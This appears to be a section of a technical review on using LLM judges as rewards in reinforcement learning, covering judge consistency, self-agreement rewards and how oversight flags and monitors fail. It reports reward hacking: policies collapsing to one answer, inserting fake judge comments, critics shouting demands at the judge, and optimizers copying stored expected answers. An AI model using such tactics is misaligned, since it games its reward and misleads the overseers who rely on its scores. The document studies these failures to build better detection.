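Developers could also make the judge more consistent before using it as the reward. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several judging procedures on medical and scientific questions. They measured how often each judge repeated its verdict over five runs and how often it agreed with the majority of three stronger models. They then trained small policies with each procedure and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

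| Change to the judge | Agreement between repeats | Accuracy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Higher in 7 of 8 settings | Higher in 3 of 8 | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| All criteria in one call instead of separate calls | Lower in 7 of 8 | Lower in 7 of 8 | Better in 6 of 16 |

In both rows, the more repeatable procedure usually gave the better policy, even though it was often less accurate in the first row. Repeatability may have little to do with this result, because scores from 0 to 10 also produced fewer ties, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward.

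In a third comparison, however, judges that gave only a verdict were the most repeatable but produced the best policy in just 3 of 16 settings. Judges that gave a verdict followed by a written critique did so in 12 of 16.

Most differences between policies were small, and the grader came from the same model family as one of the two judges. The results don't justify choosing a judge for its repeatability alone.

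### When the policy's own agreement is the reward

Some methods use no separate judge and reward the policy only for being consistent with itself. They sample many answers to each question from the policy, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward every response that matches it.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way with 32 answers per question. On two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy on new questions rose about as much as it did with real answer keys. On a third, more difficult set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level reached with real answer keys, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The policy had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

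Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behaviour maximises the reward, which encourages agreement whether or not the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, training drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

In a more recent case, from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen3 model learned to answer "1" to nearly everything. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of questions whose answer was 1. By the end, almost all its answers to each question agreed, so a flag for low agreement would have missed nearly every error.

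The collapsed policy may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received the full reward.

Drawing more answers doesn't solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a majority can be wrong. The sample may be unlucky, or the policy's most likely answer may be wrong. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The majority is right about 32% of the time with 5 samples but only 21% with 15, because a larger sample more reliably reflects which answer the policy gives most often.

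Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* why these rewards still work at first. Each training step combines many questions, and wrong majority answers to unrelated questions push the policy in unrelated directions, so their effects largely cancel. They compared each update with the update from correct labels by taking the cosine between the two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. The cosine was about 1 for majority voting, and also about 1 when they flipped 20% of the correct labels at random. It fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length.

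Even so, agreement grew faster than accuracy. Over 20 steps of training on majority answers, the gap between the policy's reward and its accuracy widened from 9 to 15 percentage points. When Wilson and colleagues trained the same model on correct answers instead, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. On new questions, the majority answer was right 84.5% of the time for the model trained on correct answers and 77.2% for the one trained on majority answers.

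Yue and Vance's reward based on the policy's own votes avoided this feedback because they fixed the answer key before training.

### What the penalty costs the flag

A disagreement penalty prevents errors that a disagreement flag could have caught, so it also changes what the absence of a flag means. In the five-judge example, suppose the five kinds of error start out equally common and a flag fires whenever the variance exceeds 2. The flag catches every kind except the one that fools all five judges, so its recall is 80%.

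Optimizing the plain average with τ = 1 reduces recall to 36%, because errors that fool more judges earn more reward. With the penalty, recall falls to 6%. If the judges agree about good answers, the penalty also reduces the number of errors per good answer by about a third compared with the plain average. This improvement comes entirely from errors that the flag could have caught. Errors that fool all five judges are exactly as common, relative to good answers, as without the penalty.

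Meanwhile, the number of flagged errors per good answer falls by 89%. A developer who used the flag to estimate how much the penalty helped would greatly overestimate the improvement. Preventing an error is usually better than flagging it, so the penalty may still be worth using, but the disagreement it suppresses is no longer an independent check on the result.

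## How can a flag be tested on a trained policy, and which other checks still work?

To test whether a consistency flag still works after training, researchers would have to follow one policy before, during and after training against the judge. At each stage, they would measure how often the judge's verdicts flip on each output and how well those flips identify the judge's errors. No published study appears to have done this, though two come close.

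In their comparison of judging procedures, Zhang and colleagues had both repeated verdicts and gold labels for responses collected during training. Their main results report the judge's repeatability and accuracy separately, each pooled over all of training, so they don't show whether the verdicts that changed were the wrong ones or whether late responses differed from early ones.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on competition mathematics against a weaker Gemini judge. They ran the judge eight times on each solution, used the share of favourable votes as the reward, and reserved an answer key for evaluation. The votes and the answer key are enough to calculate a repeat flag's recall at any point in training. The paper reports the judge's overall correlation with the answer key during training, but not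 how the votes split on wrong solutions. If Google DeepMind kept the individual votes, a reanalysis could fill much of this gap without new training.

### The missing experiment

A new experiment could follow these steps:

1. Freeze the judge, its prompt and its sampling settings. Set the flag's threshold on the starting policy's outputs and don't change it afterwards.
2. Train the policy against the judge and save at least three checkpoints: one from before training, one from near the point where true quality peaks, and one from well after it.
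3. Sample one output per prompt from each checkpoint, using both training prompts and new ones.
4. Run the flag on every output and compare the results with gold labels.

Besides recall, the researchers should report the alarm rate on correct outputs, the AUROC, and the error rate among outputs that the judge accepts every time. The last figure matters most to someone who relies on the flag, because nobody will check those outputs. The table shows what the experiment would find if the earlier worked example of stable and unstable errors were true and the flag fired when two runs of the judge disagreed.

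| Measure | Before training | Moderate optimization (τ = 0.1) | Strong optimization (τ = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40% | 9% | 96% |
| Recall | 45% | 7% | 4% |
| Alarm rate on correct answers | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Error rate among consistent accepts | 19% | 9% | 97% |

Under moderate optimization, the error rate among consistent accepts halves because the policy makes far fewer errors, even though the flag has stopped working. A researcher who reported only that rate would conclude that the flag still worked. Measuring recall and AUROC would reveal the failure before stronger optimization made it harmful.

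AUROC can also mislead when used alone. Gulati and Wunder (2026) prove in *Auditing the Judge* that, for a given share of errors, AUROC depends only on recall averaged over every possible share of outputs checked, from none to all. A developer who can check only 5% of outputs gains nothing from good recall when 80% are checked. In one of their tests, two warning scores had statistically indistinguishable AUROCs of 0.858 and 0.873, but when 5% of outputs were checked, the score with the lower AUROC caught 40% of the errors and the other caught 31%.

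Developers can compare repeat flips, order flips and held-out judges on the same outputs. Each flag needs a threshold that gives the same alarm rate on the starting policy's correct outputs, because a flag that fires more often will catch more errors even if it is no better. The held-out judge has to stay out of the reward and every decision about training. If developers use it to choose a checkpoint, they also select for its errors. The judge that solves the problem before seeing the policy's answer did well in Zhou's experiment and would be worth adding wherever it can do the task.

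The choice of judge also affects what the experiment can measure, because a repeat flag has almost nothing to detect when the judge doesn't use random sampling. In *RAR^2* (2026), a method for training on rubrics, making the judge always pick its most likely next word improved its stability but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%, compared with letting it reason at length. A developer who made that change would see fewer flips and more errors. With the usual sampling, the flag has plenty to detect, since criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench, a set of medical questions.

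Order flips can occur only when the judge compares two responses, and some strong judges produce very few. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed its verdict on only 2.0% of JudgeBench pairs, so 1,000 pairs would yield about 20 flips. A fall in recall would be easier to see with a judge that flips more often before training.

Yue and Vance found that the errors a policy memorizes for particular questions may not appear on others, so a test of the flag should report results separately for training prompts and new prompts. Pooling them could hide a large fall in the flag's recall on the training prompts.

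The flag's recall could also fall because an improved policy makes errors that are harder for any judge to see. Training a second policy with the answer key as its reward can test for this. If recall also falls on the second policy's errors when the two policies are equally accurate, training against the judge did not cause the drop. Wang trained such a policy, as did Kenton and colleagues, but both used it to compare accuracy, not flags.

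The experiment also needs several training runs. Zhou's self-play policy learned to fool its judge in three runs out of five, so a single run could by chance show either a collapse in recall or no change.

### How many labels it would take

Gold labels are the main expense when there is no answer key, and recall uses only the labels for answers that turn out to be wrong. In the worked example at τ = 0.1, 8.8% of answers are wrong, so 1,000 labels yield about 88 errors. If the true recall is 7%, the flag catches about six of them. The standard error is √(0.07 × 0.93/88), or 2.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly plus or minus 5 points. A method better suited to small counts gives an interval of 3% to 14%.

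That is precise enough to detect a collapse from 45% but not a modest decline. The next table shows how the margin of error shrinks with more labels when 8.8% of outputs are wrong.

| Labels per checkpoint | Errors expected | Margin if recall is 7% | Margin if recall is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88 | ±5 points | ±10 points |
| 2,000 | 176 | ±4 points | ±7 points |
| 4,000 | 352 | ±3 points | ±5 points |

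With 1,000 labels at each checkpoint, the experiment could easily miss a drop in recall from 45% to 35%, because the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points. As the policy improves, finding each error takes more labels.

Testing three checkpoints on two sets of prompts, with 1,000 labels for each combination, requires 6,000 labels for one training run. If an expert needs five minutes per output, that is 500 hours of work. For mathematics, labeling outputs with an answer key takes almost no work, which is a good reason to start there.

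Labelling only the flagged outputs, which developers already look at, would take much less work, but it would miss stable errors because they never raise a flag. In the worked example, training reduces the total number of errors per 1,000 outputs from 400 to 88, or by 78%. Errors in the flagged set fall from about 180 to about 6, so someone who labelled only that set would conclude that training had removed 97% of the errors. The other 82 remaining errors are in unflagged outputs.

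The experiment therefore needs a random sample of the unflagged outputs, especially those the judge accepts every time. If reviewers instead choose outputs that look suspicious, they will tend to miss errors that look right to both them and the judge.

Researchers can estimate recall more precisely without extra labels by running the flag on many more outputs than they label. In the worked example, the flag marks 9.3% of outputs, so they would need to run it on about 5,400 outputs to get 500 flagged ones. Labelling those 500 and a random 500 of the rest, then weighting each group by its true share of outputs, gives an estimate of recall to within about 3 points instead of 5, for the same 1,000 labels. This takes more judge calls, but they cost far less than experts.

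### Can developers reuse the original calibration?

Developers may not be able to skip this work by relying on labels they collected before training. Several results suggest that a judge's measured accuracy often doesn't carry over to new items, even when nobody has trained a policy against the judge.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the field report on automatic prompt optimizers, describes a judge that scored code quality from 1 to 5. After its developers tuned its prompt on 15 code directories, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them, but with the same prompt it matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 are among the 54, the judge matched on about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

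Overfitting doesn't explain all of that drop. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so some of the mismatches may be the imitator's mistakes. Tuning the judge changed its prompt, not the outputs it judged, but the example is still relevant to flags because developers often choose a threshold on a few dozen items and can overfit it in the same way.

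*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, is closer to the problem of optimized outputs. It used 6,642 human-verified labels to test judges that decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful. The judges' performance often fell to near chance when the responses came from different models, when adversarial prompts had distorted the responses, or when the type of request was more ambiguous, although earlier work had reported that such judges agree well with humans. Many attacks seemed more successful than they were because the judge had mistaken harmless responses for harmful ones. Selecting attacks by a judge's verdict favours responses the judge gets wrong, much as training against the judge does.

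*Jagged Judges* found that the pattern of how readily a judge changes its verdict transferred poorly across datasets and models. A threshold set on one dataset may therefore flag a very different share of items on another, even before training has any effect. In the same paper, agreement within a panel of models was the best low-compute predictor of which items would be unstable.

These results make the comparison policy in the proposed experiment more important. They also mean that developers who can't run the full experiment should at least label a fresh random sample from the trained policy before trusting the flag.

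### Checks that don't rely on the judge contradicting itself

A judge's scores alone cannot reveal an error that every score shares, so each alternative check has to use something besides those scores. The table compares six of these checks.

| Check | Tested on outputs optimized against the judge? | What it needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the judge's pass rate with an outside pass rate | Yes | A rule-based test or stronger judge, run on a sample | A training run that is going wrong |
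| An AI agent that reads the training logs | Yes, with planted biases | Logs of outputs and scores | When exploitation begins |
| Test cases that no honest system can pass | Yes, in prompt optimization | One or more specially written cases | Leaked answers |
| Reading the judge's internal activity | No | Labelled outputs and access to the judge's internals | Individual wrong answers |
| Choosing which items experts should label | No | Some expert labels | Items the judge knows little about |
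| A debate opponent during training | Yes | A critic trained alongside the policy | Flaws in solutions, before the judge votes |

The pass-rate comparison has the most evidence behind it. In the *SeekJudge* experiments on computer-use agents, the gap at the start of training would have been misleading. The judge CUAJudge first looked strict, with a pass rate 7.4 points below that of the rule-based test, but after 75 steps its pass rate was 17.7 points above. Another judge, OS-Themis, stayed stricter than the rules throughout, and its gap moved only from −16.9 to −13.9 points.

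The outside measure doesn't have to be perfect for this to work, because mistakes made at a steady rate leave the trend intact. On a separate benchmark, a judge built on OpenAI's Codex disagreed with the rules on 71 attempts, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from which sided with the judge on 48 of them. Such mistakes would matter much more to someone using the rules to label individual outputs.

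Where no rules exist, a stronger judge can take their place, as in the rubric experiments by Yang and colleagues. In their breakdown by criterion, the cheaper judge, which supplied the reward, rejected a criterion that the stronger one accepted at most 3.1% of the time, so nearly all the disagreements were false accepts. This suggests that a monitor could save money by using the stronger judge only on criteria the cheaper one accepted. It would miss very little, but it would not catch errors that both judges make.

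Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent the exploitation with Rubric Dropout, which removes a random part of the rubric at each training step so that no single criterion earns a reward every time. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones. The share of criteria that only the weaker judge accepted fell from 40.4% to 37.2% on medical questions and from 37.3% to 29.5% on scientific ones.

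This fits the idea that training favours errors that consistently earn a reward, which Yang and colleagues treat as an intuition and not an established mechanism. The method slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

### Finding the moment when exploitation begins

A pass-rate comparison needs a trusted second measure. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an AI agent could detect reward hacking from the training logs alone. They trained a small Qwen3 model on a judge's score plus a bonus for a planted feature, such as particular words, self-praise or a fixed format. Because they knew the score without the bonus, they could work out when exploitation began. It began in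 six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478.

Their detection agent had access to the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores but not the bonus. It compared early and late outputs, proposed a shortcut the policy might be using, and searched for the step at which use of that shortcut began to rise sharply. The best version detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates were off from the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which read each step's outputs in isolation, each missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

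The policy found a planted feature sooner when the feature was more common in good answers relative to bad ones. It found features that were about equally common in both by about step 100, but took more than 450 steps to find those that were roughly half as common in good answers as in bad ones. A policy may therefore first find the shortcuts that look most like quality.

Each run had only one planted feature, and it was always visible in the text. The policies trained by Wang and by Zhou fooled their judges with tidy solutions that contained ordinary arithmetic mistakes, and an agent looking for a new style might not notice anything unusual in them. The main comparison also covers only runs where exploitation occurred, so it gives no false-alarm rate. An agent like this could tell developers when to stop and investigate, but it could not tell them which outputs to distrust.

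Planting test cases with wrong expected answers can expose cheating. The optimizer described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* ran on 47 contract cases, one of which mistakenly listed a harmless full stop as a serious violation. Analyzing the contract would not produce that answer, but several runs scored 100% because the systems had found stored copies of the expected answers and were repeating them. Without access to those files, the score was 68.1%. Wahi, who wrote the report, now plants such cases on purpose and investigates any perfect score.

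A planted case reveals that a system has seen the answers, but it wouldn't expose a policy that had learned what the judge rewards. In the same report, an optimizer raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by filling them with terms the judge favoured, while the system became no better at finding defects.

### Looking inside the judge

A judge may have information about an answer that its verdict doesn't reflect. Gulati and Wunder tested this with three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, each of which solved mathematics problems and then judged its own solutions. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activity just before it gives a verdict, to predict whether the solution was correct. They compared the probe with the probability the judge gave to the verdict "yes".

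When reviewers could check only 5% of solutions, the probe caught more errors in all six combinations of model and dataset, with gains of 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. For Gemma 3 on GSM8K, the probe raised recall from 26% to 49%. This is promising for stable errors, because the probe gives a graded score even when the judge would repeat the same verdict every time.

But the probe lost accuracy in all six tests when it moved from one mathematics dataset to the other, with AUROC falling by 0.04 to 0.27. In five of the six, the judge's own probability then did better than the probe. The number format of the model's weights and the maximum length of its answers also changed, so the cause is unclear. Training a policy against the judge would change the outputs too, perhaps in a more damaging way.

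Gulati and Wunder did not test outputs optimized against the judge, and they exclude deliberate manipulation from their claims. They also note that the probe may have learned what the judge believes instead of what is true, since the two usually match. A probe that detects belief would miss the errors that training favours, because the judge is sure they are correct. Labelled outputs from the trained policy could show which of the two the probe learned, and developers would need them anyway to recalibrate it.

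### Spending expert labels where the judge is ignorant

Developers who have to buy labels can try to choose the most useful ones. A judge may be uncertain about an item because it lacks information about it, or because experts disagree about it. Another label helps in the first case but not much in the second, and a flip rate or vote split doesn't distinguish between them.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two by treating the judge's prediction as a number of imaginary labels. Suppose the judge predicts that 80% of experts would approve an answer, and past labels show that its predictions are worth about five real ones. The prediction then counts as four approvals and one rejection. If five experts give one approval and four rejections, the combined estimate is five of each. An even split based on only ten labels, real and imaginary,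 leaves room for ignorance. The same split based on a thousand would mean that experts really do disagree. In symbols,

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + what one more label would reveal,

and Lail sends experts the items on which the last term is largest.

The main test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. When only a tenth of the items could be chosen, this rule removed 83% more error than choosing the items with the most total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels so far is much simpler and did about as well. The judge's stated confidence was useless as a guide. In a separate test with descriptions of loaded dice, it averaged 91 out of 100 when the judge had no information and 15 when the judge was almost exactly right.

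None of these items came from a policy trained against the judge, and Lail says the method has no defence against a judge that manipulates the signals it relies on. For a trained policy, the tie with the simple rule may be the more useful finding, because counting labels doesn't depend on the judge's output and the policy can't influence the count by getting the judge's approval. Chosen labels still can't replace the random sample, because only that sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many errors remain.

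### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

Kenton and colleagues changed what the judge sees during training. In their debate version, the policy writes a solution, the same model in a second role writes a critique, and the judge reads both before voting. If the solution wins a share r of the eight votes, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. The critic is therefore rewarded for getting the judge to notice flaws.

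Without the critic, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth. The policy had learned to insert fake judge comments, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
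|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge and training on the answer key. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more when there is no answer key, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

The critic's success depended on a word limit and on training alongside the policy. In early runs without a limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every debate because length swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Critics that didn't train alongside the policy did no better than no critic. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques in bold and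 capital letters that demanded a verdict against the solver, and conclude that the critic was exploiting the judge too.

A consistency flag can treat the critique as a variation of the input, chosen to make the judge change its mind. The flag could then catch an error that the judge makes on every repeat and swap, but nobody has measured this. In *Jagged Judges*, judges that changed their verdict under pressure went from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right, so a flag based on critiques could raise many false alarms.

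Debate needs no gold labels during training, but Kenton and colleagues used them to confirm that it was working. All their tasks were mathematics problems with known answers. For essays, advice and research, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using the verdicts of a more powerful held-out judge in place of gold labels.
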